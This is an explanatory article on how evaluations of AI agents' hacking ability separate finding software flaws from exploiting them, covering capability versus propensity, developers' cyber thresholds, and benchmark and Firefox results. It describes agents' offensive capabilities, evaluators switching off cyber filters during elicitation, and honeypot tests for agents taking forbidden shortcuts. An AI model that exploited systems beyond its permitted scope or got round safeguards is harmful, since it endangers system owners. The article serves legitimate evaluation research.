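# Separating discovery from action in evaluations of AI agents' hacking ability

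## What cyber evaluations of AI agents measure

A cyber evaluation of an AI agent tests how much of the work of breaking into computers the agent can do. AI developers, government institutes and academic groups run these evaluations, often to judge, before a model's public release, what it could do for an attacker. The main result is usually the share of tasks the agent completed. That figure doesn't separate finding a weakness from exploiting it, or what the agent could do from what it chose to do.

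The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an AI agent as a system that adaptively performs complex tasks, uses tools and interacts with its environment, with little or no human oversight. Most current agents are built around a large language model. Software called a scaffold gives the model the task, runs the commands it writes and returns the output, and the model then produces its next step. This loop continues until the agent signals that it has finished or reaches a limit on time or text. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), a paper on agents that search for software flaws, adds a memory of earlier interactions.

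Each run leaves a transcript of the model's written reasoning, its commands and the replies to them. In one early analysis, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gathered 6,390 transcripts from nine models on 71 tasks. Many ran to more than 10,000 words, according to *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a fuller account of the same work.

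### The stages of an attack

Defenders have long described attacks as a sequence. Lockheed Martin's Cyberattack Chain has seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) applies this chain to AI models, together with MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of observed attacker behaviour sorted by the goal of each step and the means of reaching it. For most tests of agents, a coarser sequence is enough, in which the attacker surveys the target, discovers a weakness, exploits it, moves through the network and reaches the goal.

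Discovery means finding a weakness, or a route to a target, that an attacker could use. The definition includes routes because some intrusions need no software flaw, such as those that use a password left in a shared file. Exploitation means turning a weakness into actual access or control. The seven-stage chain includes exploitation but has no discovery stage, and Rodriguez and colleagues list vulnerability research mainly under reconnaissance. An evaluator using the chain therefore has to add a separate category for discovery to score it on its own.

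Researchers disagree about whether proving that a flaw is real belongs with finding it or with exploiting it. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and two universities, distinguishes discovering a vulnerability from validating it. Discovery means reporting a real weakness without being pointed to it. Validation means confirming or rejecting a candidate and, if it is real, producing an input or procedure that demonstrates it. The survey counts that demonstration as validation even when it is a working exploit, and it leaves out whatever an attacker does next. *ExploitBench* (2026), a benchmark of exploit-building, draws the line earlier, between triggering a flaw and developing the trigger into a working exploit. Building a working exploit is therefore the final step of discovery and validation in the survey, but the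 main skill tested in the benchmark. Under the definitions used here, an input that only crashes a program belongs with discovery, because it shows the weakness without giving access, and an exploit that gives control belongs with exploitation.

Some abilities do not fit into any one stage. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security, describes a scoring system in *Introducing SOLVE+* that rates the difficulty of an operation on six of them: vulnerability research, exploit development, reconnaissance, social engineering, staying unnoticed, and planning across the whole operation. The ratings describe how hard each step would be for a human, and a test's designers assign them before any model attempts the test.

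### The main test formats

In a capture-the-flag task, the agent must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden string, the flag. The format comes from security training and competitions, and it appeals to evaluators because the string either matches or does not. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* says the agent must both identify and exploit the weakness, so the flag is evidence of both abilities together. A missing flag is much less informative, because the agent may have failed at any step. AISI also notes that even expert-level tasks of this kind test specific skills in isolation. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, lists further limits: little realism, limited complexity and poor representation of the monitoring that defenders use.

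In a known-vulnerability task, the agent doesn't have to find the weakness. The tester describes it and asks the agent either to reproduce it or to exploit it, and these tasks differ considerably in difficulty. The main task in *CyberGym* (2025) is to reproduce a known flaw in real software by producing an input that triggers it. *ExploitGym* (2026) requires a working attack. The agent must capture a flag, and a second AI model then reads the transcript to confirm that the agent used the intended flaw and not an easier one nearby. Testers can also withhold parts of the description to see how performance changes with less guidance.

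An open search gives the agent software without pointing it to a flaw. Evaluators most want the agent to find a zero-day, a weakness unknown to the software's maintainers. Grading is difficult because nobody knows all the flaws in real software. Lbath and colleagues therefore score the share of an agent's reported results that hold up, which they can check without knowing what the agent missed. *MobileCybench* (2026) instead uses executable checks of security properties that an application should keep. An exploit scores if it breaks one of these properties, even through a flaw that nobody knew of when the check was written. However, the agent has to submit an exploit that the tester can replay, so a correct finding without one earns no credit.

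A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines on which evaluators can test multi-step attacks. One of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover of a corporate network, and AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. Evaluators can count the steps an agent completes as well as the attacks it finishes. AISI says its ranges have no active defenders, no defensive tooling, and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm.

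| Format | What the agent receives | What earns credit | Place of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag task | A prepared system | The hidden string | Merged with exploitation |
| Known-vulnerability task | A description of the weakness | A reproduction or a working exploit | Supplied by the tester |
| Open search for zero-days | Software, with no pointer | A finding that survives review or an automatic check | The main object |
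| Cyber range | A starting position and a goal | The goal, or steps towards it | One or more steps among many |

An end-to-end test requires the agent to carry an attack from its starting point to its final goal. Ranges are usually end-to-end, but smaller tests can be too. The starting point varies, and an agent that begins with access to the internal network skips the steps an outsider would need to get in. Rodriguez and colleagues also list knowledge quizzes, forecasting studies and studies of how much a model helps a human user, none of which requires an agent to carry out an attack by itself. Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, warns against directly comparing even the tests that do, because their tasks, scaffolds and success criteria differ.

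### Two ways of separating discovery from action

One way to separate discovery from action is to score discovery and exploitation as different abilities. *AgentXploit* (2026), which tests agents on real flaws in other AI agents' software, has analysis-only, exploitation-only and end-to-end modes. In the exploitation-only mode, the tester gives the agent the true description of the vulnerability and the objective of the attack. If an agent fails end to end but succeeds when given this information, its obstacle was probably discovery. If it fails in both modes, exploitation is an obstacle too. This reasoning assumes that the agent was trying in both modes.

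The other way separates capability from propensity. Capability is what a model can do when it tries and is well equipped. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", and distinguishes competence, which is having the ability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully. Propensity is how often, under stated conditions, a model does something it is able to do. When an agent sees a route and declines to take it, a test that separates capability from propensity records that the agent declined, instead of counting the run as inability.

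*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) shows why capability and propensity need different mathematics. A standard model of ability gives the chance of success on a task as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a is the sharpness of the transition and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. In this model, more ability always raises the chance of success. For a propensity, the paper uses the product σ(a(θ − L)) × σ(a(U − θ)), up to a scaling factor, where θ is now the strength of the tendency. This product is high only when θ lies between a lower limit L and an upper limit U. Readiness to act could plausibly have this shape in security work, since an agent with too little would leave a permitted test unfinished and one with too much would enter systems it should leave alone. The paper also criticises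 existing tests of propensity because they often fail to separate it from capability, or from the mechanisms that make a model refuse.

An agent's exploitation rate is the share of runs in which it tries to exploit a weakness (its propensity), multiplied by its success rate when it tries. Suppose an agent finds a weakness in each of 100 runs and exploits it in 20. It could have tried every time and succeeded in 20% of its attempts, or tried only 20 times and succeeded every time. In the second case, a tester who reports an exploitation ability of 20% may have overlooked a good deal of refusal-masked capability, meaning ability that a test misses because the model declined the task. How much depends on whether the 80 declined runs were as easy as the other 20. A model may also refuse to look for the weakness in the first place.

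Capability and propensity also call for different test conditions. To measure capability, evaluators use elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do. This can involve removing safeguards against misuse, which include trained refusals as well as separate filters and monitors. AISI's *Incident Report* on a July 2026 cyber evaluation says that the institute had switched off the developers' cyber filters and opened internet access to see the models' maximum ability. The rate at which models show restraint in such a set-up does not carry over to the public product. A test of propensity has to keep the conditions that matter in use, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that those conditions may be unknown or changing. The less certain the deployer is about them, the more the evaluation must rely on capability.

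A model's capabilities and propensities both bear on risk. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of a model that obediently helps a malicious user, which is dangerous even though it does what its user intends. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for AI requires developers to examine both capabilities and propensities. The acceptable level of either depends on the risk threshold that a developer or regulator has set.

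### One transcript, four readings

In a hypothetical test, an agent in a small network has instructions to assess the network's security and retrieve a record from an internal server. The agent surveys the machines and finds a service with a weakness that would let an attacker in. It writes a short report that names the service and recommends a repair, then stops without touching the server that holds the record. The transcript contains no failed attempt and no stated refusal.

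A grader who looks only for the record marks the run as a failure, perhaps rightly, since the agent may not have known how to exploit what it had found. Another reader sees a refusal, in which the model's training led it to offer a report instead of attacking. To a professional, the run may look like good judgement. Penetration testing, the authorised simulation of an attack, exists so that the owner can repair weaknesses, and a careful tester might well report a serious one before doing anything that could disrupt the network. *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a student project by Ho at Stanford, scores agents on the quality of their findings and on safe operation, and the agent in this invented example could do well under a similar scheme. The attempt may also be unfinished, because the agent took the report for the whole job or reached its text limit just after writing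 it.

The test's scope and logs can partly settle why the agent stopped. The evaluator should first check the scope, meaning the systems and actions that the task permits. If the scope excluded the internal server, the agent was complying with it by stopping, but if the scope explicitly included the server, the case for good judgement is weaker. The log should also show whether the agent ended the run or reached a limit, and whether an outside filter blocked a step, in which case the model itself declined nothing. The evaluator also needs to know that the weakness was real and led to the record, because tasks can be faulty. AISI's *Incident Report* describes runs in which a misconfigured prompt implied that no solution existed within the intended scope.

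Testing the remaining explanations requires further runs. The evaluator can give the agent the same weakness as a known-vulnerability task, with clear permission to exploit it. Repeated failure would support the explanation that the agent lacks the skill, while success would show that it has the skill but not why it stopped. The evaluator can also give the original task to a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. If that version continues where the ordinary one stopped, refusal becomes a more likely explanation. To test whether the attempt was merely unfinished, the evaluator can raise the limit on the agent's text or plainly instruct it to continue.

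Resampling means restarting a model many times from one point in a recorded run to see how often it acts the same way. If the hypothetical agent exploits the weakness in half of the restarts, the original transcript shows only one of two common outcomes and is poor evidence of a settled habit. A honeypot test leaves a forbidden shortcut within reach to see whether the agent takes it. If the agent avoids the shortcut but uses the same kind of route when the scope allows it, it is responding to permission, as it must be if its restraint reflects good judgement. Any explanation the agent gives is also worth recording, although the stated reason may not be what caused the behaviour.

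An agent may refuse a step that it would have failed anyway. Because it never tried the step, the original run does not show that it lacked the skill. Whether the run counts against the agent's score depends on the test's rule for refusals.

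## Deciding what a score must establish

Whether discovery and exploitation need separate scores depends on the claim an evaluator wants to test. Only an end-to-end test can confirm that a model could take over a company's network by itself. But such a test could miss a model's ability to help a skilled attacker find new flaws, because the model might find a flaw and then fail at a later step. Many of these claims come from AI developers' published safety frameworks, which set thresholds of ability or risk that call for further assessment or stronger safeguards.

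### What the thresholds require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) restates the Critical threshold. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity level for many hardened, real-world critical systems. A model also reaches it if it can devise and execute novel, end-to-end attack strategies against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. A hardened system is one its owner has deliberately made difficult to attack.

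The zero-day condition requires both discovery and exploitation. A model that finds new flaws but leaves a person to build the exploits does not meet it, and neither does a model that exploits only flaws other people have found. Separate scores would show which ability such a model lacks. The complete-attack condition does not mention zero-days. A model might meet it using stolen passwords and badly configured machines, so a poor score at finding software flaws does not rule out a complete attack. Since either condition is enough for a Critical rating, an evaluator has to rule out both to place a model below Critical. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it could not do this for its Astra model.

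*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body the Frontier Model Forum, sets out the thresholds of six member developers as of January 2026. Most combine helping people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks with carrying out whole attacks without human help. The report adds that nearly every company treats the discovery of zero-day exploits as a major marker. That phrase conflates two abilities, finding an unknown flaw and turning it into a working attack.

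Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its threshold by harm. A model reaches "Cyber uplift level 1" when it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Google sets such levels by tracing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and identifying the minimum abilities a model would need. Discovery could be enough on one path but useless on another, and the threshold is worded without priority for either path.

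The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds, none of them for cyber. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and the others concern misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. The Frontier Model Forum's comparison quotes older Anthropic wording that gave novel zero-day exploit chains as one example of a dangerous ability, but Anthropic rewrote the policy on February 24, 2026, after the comparison appeared. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) describes a separate document, written to satisfy state law, that sorts models into tiers of cyber offence ability.

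The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI leaves developers to define the risk tiers, according to *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that METR, an independent evaluation group, based mainly on the Code. The template describes cyber offence as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or increasing the impact they can achieve. Its August 2025 version included an example tier for models that could carry out damaging attacks on their own, at a cost no higher than that of human experts. It proposed measuring this by whether a model achieves 50% reliability on offensive challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. A developer using this measure would be inferring a model's ability to carry out damaging real-world attacks from its success on set challenges, so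 the reliability of the inference would depend on the quality of the challenges.

| Threshold | What the model must be able to do | Would discovery alone be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating discovery and exploitation | Possibly, if discovery is the bottleneck |
| OpenAI, Critical: zero-day condition | Find new flaws in many hardened critical systems and build working exploits | No |
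| OpenAI, Critical: complete-attack condition | Plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets | No |
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person to find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | No |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Compromise a well-protected corporate network from end to end | No |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Find and reliably exploit critical zero-days before defenders can patch them | No |
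| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | Depends on the scenario |
| METR, example tier | Carry out damaging attacks at or below the cost of human experts | No |

### The case for separate scores

A model that only finds flaws would not reach most of these thresholds, but an attacker can combine it with other help. A team that already knows how to write exploits would gain a great deal from a steady supply of new flaws. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers' frameworks generally contain little about highly skilled, well-resourced groups, although these may be able to cause the greatest harm. A discovery score is most informative about these groups and much less informative about novices, who could not use a flaw even if a model found one for them.

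Another AI model can also supply the missing part. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study from the research institute RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) saw one model build on progress that another model had already made, which saved time and money. This was a single observation in a test environment, but it means that an attacker does not need one model that can do everything.

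A model that can exploit flaws but not discover them is still dangerous, because many owners are slow to repair known flaws. Unskilled attackers used to need malicious code from better programmers to exploit even a published flaw. Sperisen and colleagues found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can now write and run such code on demand, and they think it reasonable to assume that novices can exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if not already. They infer this from exercises and did not test it on live systems. The model mainly saves effort when attack code for a flaw already circulates, but it supplies a skill the attacker lacked when nobody has published any. A separate exploitation score would record the danger in both cases, whereas a threshold that requires zero-days would miss it.

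The argument from defence is that a software maintainer who learns of a flaw can often repair it without building a working attack, whereas an attacker needs the attack. Progress in discovery alone should therefore help defenders more than progress in exploitation, and a combined score doesn't show which has improved. Anthropic uses a related distinction in the safeguards for its Fable 5 model. It considers all security capabilities useful to both sides, and aims to block uses that help attackers far more than defenders.

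However, discovery favours defenders only if they hear of the flaw first and act on it. In a draft framework for judging ways round a model's safeguards, Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. According to SecurityBrief UK, the company reasons that identifying this flaw before its public disclosure would have greatly helped attackers, while identifying it today gives them nothing new, because scanners and existing models can already do so. Two models with the same discovery score could therefore pose very different risks, depending on whether the flaws they found were already public. Defenders also need some skill in exploitation, since a demonstration helps them decide which of many reported flaws are real and urgent, so both scores are relevant to attack and defence.

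### The case for testing only complete attacks

Critics of partial scores can reply that an attack usually does its harm when it reaches its goal. A discovery score may alarm people about a model that cannot use anything it finds, or reassure them about one that gets in by other means. Even high scores on both discovery and action do not show how often the model could find a weakness and then exploit it.

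Suppose a test has 100 tasks, each with one flaw. The agent finds the flaw in 80 tasks and, when the tester describes the flaw, exploits it in 50. If success at one step is unrelated to success at the other, multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of 40 tasks in which the agent can do both. If the 20 flaws it missed are all among the 50 it can exploit, the figure is only 30. If it found every flaw it can exploit, the figure is 50. Leaving aside chance variation between runs, the separate scores narrow the combined result only to between 30 and 50, and the evaluator needs an end-to-end test to narrow it further.

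Separate scores can also set an upper limit on how many tasks an agent could complete by itself. If the agent had exploited only two flaws out of 100 with full information, it could not have completed more than two of the tasks alone, however good it was at discovery. A low score on either discovery or exploitation can therefore count against a claim that requires both, provided that the agent was trying and had suitable tools. But a low exploitation rate per flaw doesn't rule out breaking into a target. Real systems can contain many flaws, and a model that can exploit one in fifty may still get in if it finds enough of them.

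Attacks also include work that neither score covers. GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* summarizes Anthropic's study of 832 accounts that the company had banned for misuse. The study found that malicious users were applying AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations, and that AI could chain many parts of an attack together. The sample includes only cases with enough detail for a thorough assessment, so it may not be typical of misuse in general. Still, this evidence from real attackers suggests that an evaluator who stops at exploitation will miss some of what they use AI for.

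The Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping both kinds of evidence. It lists five abilities to assess: planning an attack, discovering a zero-day exploit, developing complex malware, gaining further privileges inside a system, and attacking a hardened target autonomously. It advises developers to consider these together and use several evaluations, because a single result is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. The Forum acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence is enough. The objection to partial scores is a convincing reason to run end-to-end tests as well, but not to discard information about where a model fails.

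### From ability to risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that measuring ability does not measure risk. This is a more basic objection, and it applies to every score, including the result of a complete attack. Risk assessment usually involves identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur, and estimating how bad the consequences will be. A benchmark identifies a hazard and helps estimate how often it will occur, but that also depends on whether attackers adopt the tool. They are more likely to adopt it if it cuts costs, lets them attack more targets, requires little expertise, or helps them avoid detection. The consequences depend on who the attackers are, whether the tool makes new kinds of attack possible, and how many more people it enables to attack.

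Lukošiūtė and Swanda use the example of phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal information or gain access. Language models write convincing phishing emails, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. They suggest that writing the email may never have been the difficult part, although they allow that adoption could be slow. A large improvement at one stage of an attack changes little if another stage limits attackers, so an evaluator who scores stages separately needs a view about the bottleneck before deciding which stage to measure.

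Lukošiūtė and Swanda also ran a case study with 100 technical questions of the kind an attacker might put to a chat assistant. The three models tested, all long superseded, complied with at least 90% of the questions, and the best of them answered 55% correctly. Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk to be moderate, because the assistants sped up known techniques without enabling complete novices to carry out whole attacks. The figures alone might have suggested a more serious danger.

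They discuss the objection that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become threatening, so broad testing works as an early warning, even for abilities that attackers do not yet use. They accept that their framework is incomplete but answer that researchers have limited time and must set priorities somehow. Both points seem right, and they are compatible if evaluators report only ability and leave the estimate of risk to a later step. At Google, that step comes after a model reaches a threshold, when the company's review of the remaining risk can consider factors that no hacking test measures: how widely it will deploy the model, what other public models already offer, and how often people have attempted similar misuse.

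RAND's work supplies some of the missing evidence about who gains. In an earlier trial, its researchers gave participants eight hours to work on hacking challenges. The participants included novices and technical users, some with a background in security. Access to the leading models of August 2025 as chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges. Sperisen and colleagues then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when processes stalled.

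This result overturns the 2025 judgement that novices still could not complete a whole attack, at least for exercises of this kind. It also shows the value of the human baseline that Lukošiūtė and Swanda had asked for, since the agent's score alone would not have shown that people with chatbots failed at the same tasks. The cost and the simple prompts are directly relevant to whether attackers would adopt the tool. The study is much weaker on consequences, because the target systems were passive and, as Sperisen and colleagues point out, tests of this type leave out the help that AI gives to defenders. They call for environments in which active defenders can detect and counter the attack.

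The challenges were capture-the-flag tasks, so the result also combines discovery with exploitation. That matters little for a claim about novices, who need the agent to do nearly everything. A skilled team might want help with only discovery or only exploitation, and the study does not show how much better the agent is than such a team at either.

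## Scoring the finding of a flaw apart from its use

Benchmark designers have published two ways to measure discovery by itself. They can make discovery a separate task with its own rule for success, or keep one task and vary how much they tell the agent about the flaw. The main benchmarks of both kinds require the agent to prove its finding by running something, so a discovery score usually includes some of the work that comes after discovery.

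### Discovery as a task of its own

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) has three tasks for each of 40 real flaws in 25 open-source systems. The flaws come from bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses, and the payments ranged from $10 to $30,485. In the Detect task, the agent receives the system's code, access to any running servers and any logins it needs, but no description of a flaw. In the Exploit task, it also receives the details of one flaw and a checking program that defines what the attack must achieve. In the Patch task, it receives the flaw's details and must repair the code.

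Detect is the hardest of the three to grade, because the agent may pursue any flaw in the system. The agent submits its attack as a program, which the evaluator runs on the current system and then on versions that each have one known flaw repaired. If the attack works on the current system but fails on a repaired version, it evidently depended on the repaired flaw. For example, one system let users delete other people's projects because the code never checked their permission. An attack that deletes a project before the repair but not after it must have exploited the missing check. A submission also earns credit if it breaks a condition that the running system should always meet, such as the server staying available.

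The Exploit task applies the supplied checking program in the same way, before and after the repair. A patch succeeds if the system still passes its ordinary tests and the reference attack no longer works. Zhang and colleagues gave eight agents up to three attempts at each task. Three of the agents were commercial coding agents, and the other five ran in a simple scaffold that the researchers wrote.

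| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| OpenAI Codex CLI, o3-high | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| OpenAI Codex CLI, o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% |
| Custom agent, o3-high | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| Custom agent, GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Custom agent, Gemini 2.5 | 2.5% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| Custom agent, Claude 3.7 | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
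| Custom agent, DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50.0% |

Every agent did far better when the testers described the flaw. The custom agent with GPT-4.1 detected none of the flaws, yet exploited more than half of them once it was given descriptions. A tester who ran only the Detect task would have missed this ability. The scaffold also had a large effect. The o3-high model repaired 35% of the flaws when run in the custom scaffold and 90% when run in OpenAI's coding agent, so the scores apply to agents, not to models alone.

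Like MobileCybench, Detect gives no credit for a correct finding without a working attack, so it does not test discovery alone. This probably explains little of the GPT-4.1 agent's score of zero, because that agent could often write the attack when it knew the flaw. An agent that finds a genuine flaw the designers never added to the benchmark also earns credit only if its attack breaks one of the monitored conditions. Both features make the Detect score understate the agent's ability to find flaws. Refusals lower some scores too. The o3-high version of Codex CLI refused 14.1% of the time, while five of the eight agents never refused.

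### Giving the agent graded hints

Zhang and colleagues also varied the task from Detect to Exploit by giving agents increasingly detailed hints. The first hint is the general category of the weakness, taken from a standard catalogue. The second adds the title of the original bug report, and the third provides the whole report, which makes the task identical to Exploit. Success rose with the amount of information. Across all eight agents, bounties for detected flaws totalled $9,700 without a hint and $18,705 with the category alone.

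The catalogue has fewer than 1,000 categories, so an attacker without inside knowledge could run the agent once for each. Zhang and colleagues compare this to spending more computation on the same problem. So, in principle, an attacker could pay for more runs in place of a category hint, but more runs could not replace a full report. The score with a category hint is therefore a better guide to what a well-funded attacker could discover than the score with no hint.

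Comparisons of this kind go back at least to Fang and colleagues (2024), who tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 published flaws in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. The agent exploited 87% of the flaws when given their public descriptions, but only one of the 15 (7%) without them. This was fairly reassuring at the time, since the agent seemed to depend on somebody else's discovery. But the low figure came from one agent design and a very small set of flaws. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), teams of agents that shared what they had learned exploited unpublished flaws in a follow-up study.

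*CyberGym* applied the idea on a much larger scale, with 1,507 past flaws from 188 projects. All came from a Google service that feeds programs large numbers of random inputs and records the crashes. Most are memory-handling errors in C or C++ programs. The benchmark has four levels, which differ in how much information the agent gets.

| Level | What the agent receives besides the vulnerable code | Situation it imitates |
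|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | An open search |
| 1 | A short description of the flaw | A public report without a demonstration |
| 2 | Also a record of where the program crashed | A report that gives the exact location |
| 3 | Also the repair and the repaired code | A published repair that many users have not installed |

At every level, the agent has to produce an input that crashes the version of the program from before the repair but not the version from after it. None of the levels tests exploitation. Level 0 measures discovery, and the other three measure how well the agent can demonstrate a flaw that somebody else has found.

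GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.5% of the flaws at level 0, about 9% at level 1, and more at the higher levels, which give extra information. The level 0 figure only approximates a discovery rate, because the agent may look for any flaw in the code but fails if it finds a real flaw other than the one that the repair removed. The descriptions show the agent where to look and often state the condition that triggers the crash, so the difference between levels 0 and 1 reflects both easier searching and easier triggering.

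CyberGym addresses the first of these problems with an open search that has no target flaw. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 searched the latest versions of 431 projects, and manual checks confirmed that they had found 25 different zero-days. In the main test, agents trying to reproduce old flaws had accidentally triggered nine more. An open search gives credit for any real finding, but it yields a count rather than a percentage.

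In the original experiments, the best agent reproduced 22% of the flaws at level 1. Claude Opus 4.6 has since scored 74%, according to *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The review calls the benchmark essentially saturated, meaning that better models can hardly score any higher. It also notes that leading models crash the program in at least 95% of tasks if any flaw counts, so in many of the remaining failures the agent probably triggered the wrong flaw. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) is a successor with 920 flaws from 139 projects, and agents have to discover, demonstrate and repair them.

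None of these benchmarks shows whether discovery is the step that holds attackers back. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind use records of real attacks to address that question. They assembled a collection of typical attack sequences from more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and a large set of incident records. They look for bottlenecks in each sequence, meaning stages that attackers find very difficult, and then judge how much the abilities a model has shown in tests would ease them. The method is limited because past attempts only show where attackers have tried to use AI so far, and stronger models might help them elsewhere.

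### Firefox: many flaws, few exploits

In early 2026, Anthropic scored discovery and exploitation separately on the same real software, the Firefox browser. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) first had Claude Opus 4.6 look for published flaws in old versions of the browser. It found a high percentage of them, but some might have been in its training data, so the researchers moved to the current version, where any flaw the model found would be new.

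By the end of the project, the model had scanned nearly 6,000 source files and the team had sent 112 reports to Mozilla, which makes Firefox. Over two weeks, the model found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. According to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs in total, so most of the other reports described real defects that Mozilla did not class as security flaws.

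The researchers then gave Opus 4.6 the flaws they had submitted and asked it to exploit them, which required reading and writing a file on the target system. They ran this test several hundred times, at a cost of about $4,000, and the model succeeded in two cases. Those exploits worked only in a test environment that lacked some of the browser's normal protections, including the sandbox, which limits the damage when an attacker takes over one part of the program. Ben Asher and colleagues concluded that the model was much better at finding these flaws than at exploiting them, and that finding them was about ten times cheaper.

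The two results can't be compared directly, though, because the 22 flaws are a count out of an unknown total, while the two exploits came from a roughly known number of attempts. The standard of proof was also much higher for an exploit than for a flaw. And some of the flaws may not have allowed this kind of attack. ExploitGym's designers told Epoch AI that they think only 60–70% of the flaws it includes can let an attacker run code. But even if most of the Firefox flaws were unusable, two successes in several hundred attempts is a very low rate.

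In April Anthropic repeated the exploit test, now as a formal benchmark, with its next model, Claude Mythos Preview, which produced working exploits 181 times and got part of the way on 29 more attempts. The change in procedure makes the comparison with Opus 4.6 inexact, but it could hardly account for a jump from two to 181. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was worried less about the model's skill at finding flaws than about its ability to turn them into the building blocks of an exploit and combine these into complete attacks.

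### Whether discovery improved as much

According to Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026), Mozilla said that early access to Mythos Preview had helped it identify 271 vulnerabilities before the release of Firefox 150, about twelve times as many as Opus 4.6 had found. But the number of flaws found depends on how hard people look as well as on the model, and the amount of searching was not fixed.

Epoch AI had the same difficulty measuring discovery across the industry. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. It could not build a similar index for discovery because leading models had already saturated every benchmark it knew of for finding flaws in source code, so it used published counts from 21 organisations instead. The number of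 high-severity and critical flaws exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and by 262% in May.

These increases coincided with Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. An older model might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for as much searching. Epoch AI gives the example of curl, a heavily audited software library whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than the earlier tools. The review concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model's advantages probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

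The curl result is weaker evidence than it first appears, because earlier tools may already have removed nearly every flaw, leaving even a much better model little to find. Still, the review is right to treat the industry counts as inconclusive. It also suggests that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms partly because it could build exploits, which confirm that a suspected flaw is real. If so, better exploitation can raise a model's discovery score even when the tester reports the two separately.

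### The same tests a year apart

Forescout, a security company, gave AI models the same four small tasks in 2025 and 2026. Two tasks required spotting a flaw in a short piece of code, and the other two required building a working exploit for a simple program. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMs Fall Short in Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation*, 48% and 55% of the 50 models tested in 2025 failed the discovery tasks, while 66% and 93% failed the exploit tasks. In 2026, all eight models tested passed both discovery tasks, four built the first exploit, and two built the second.

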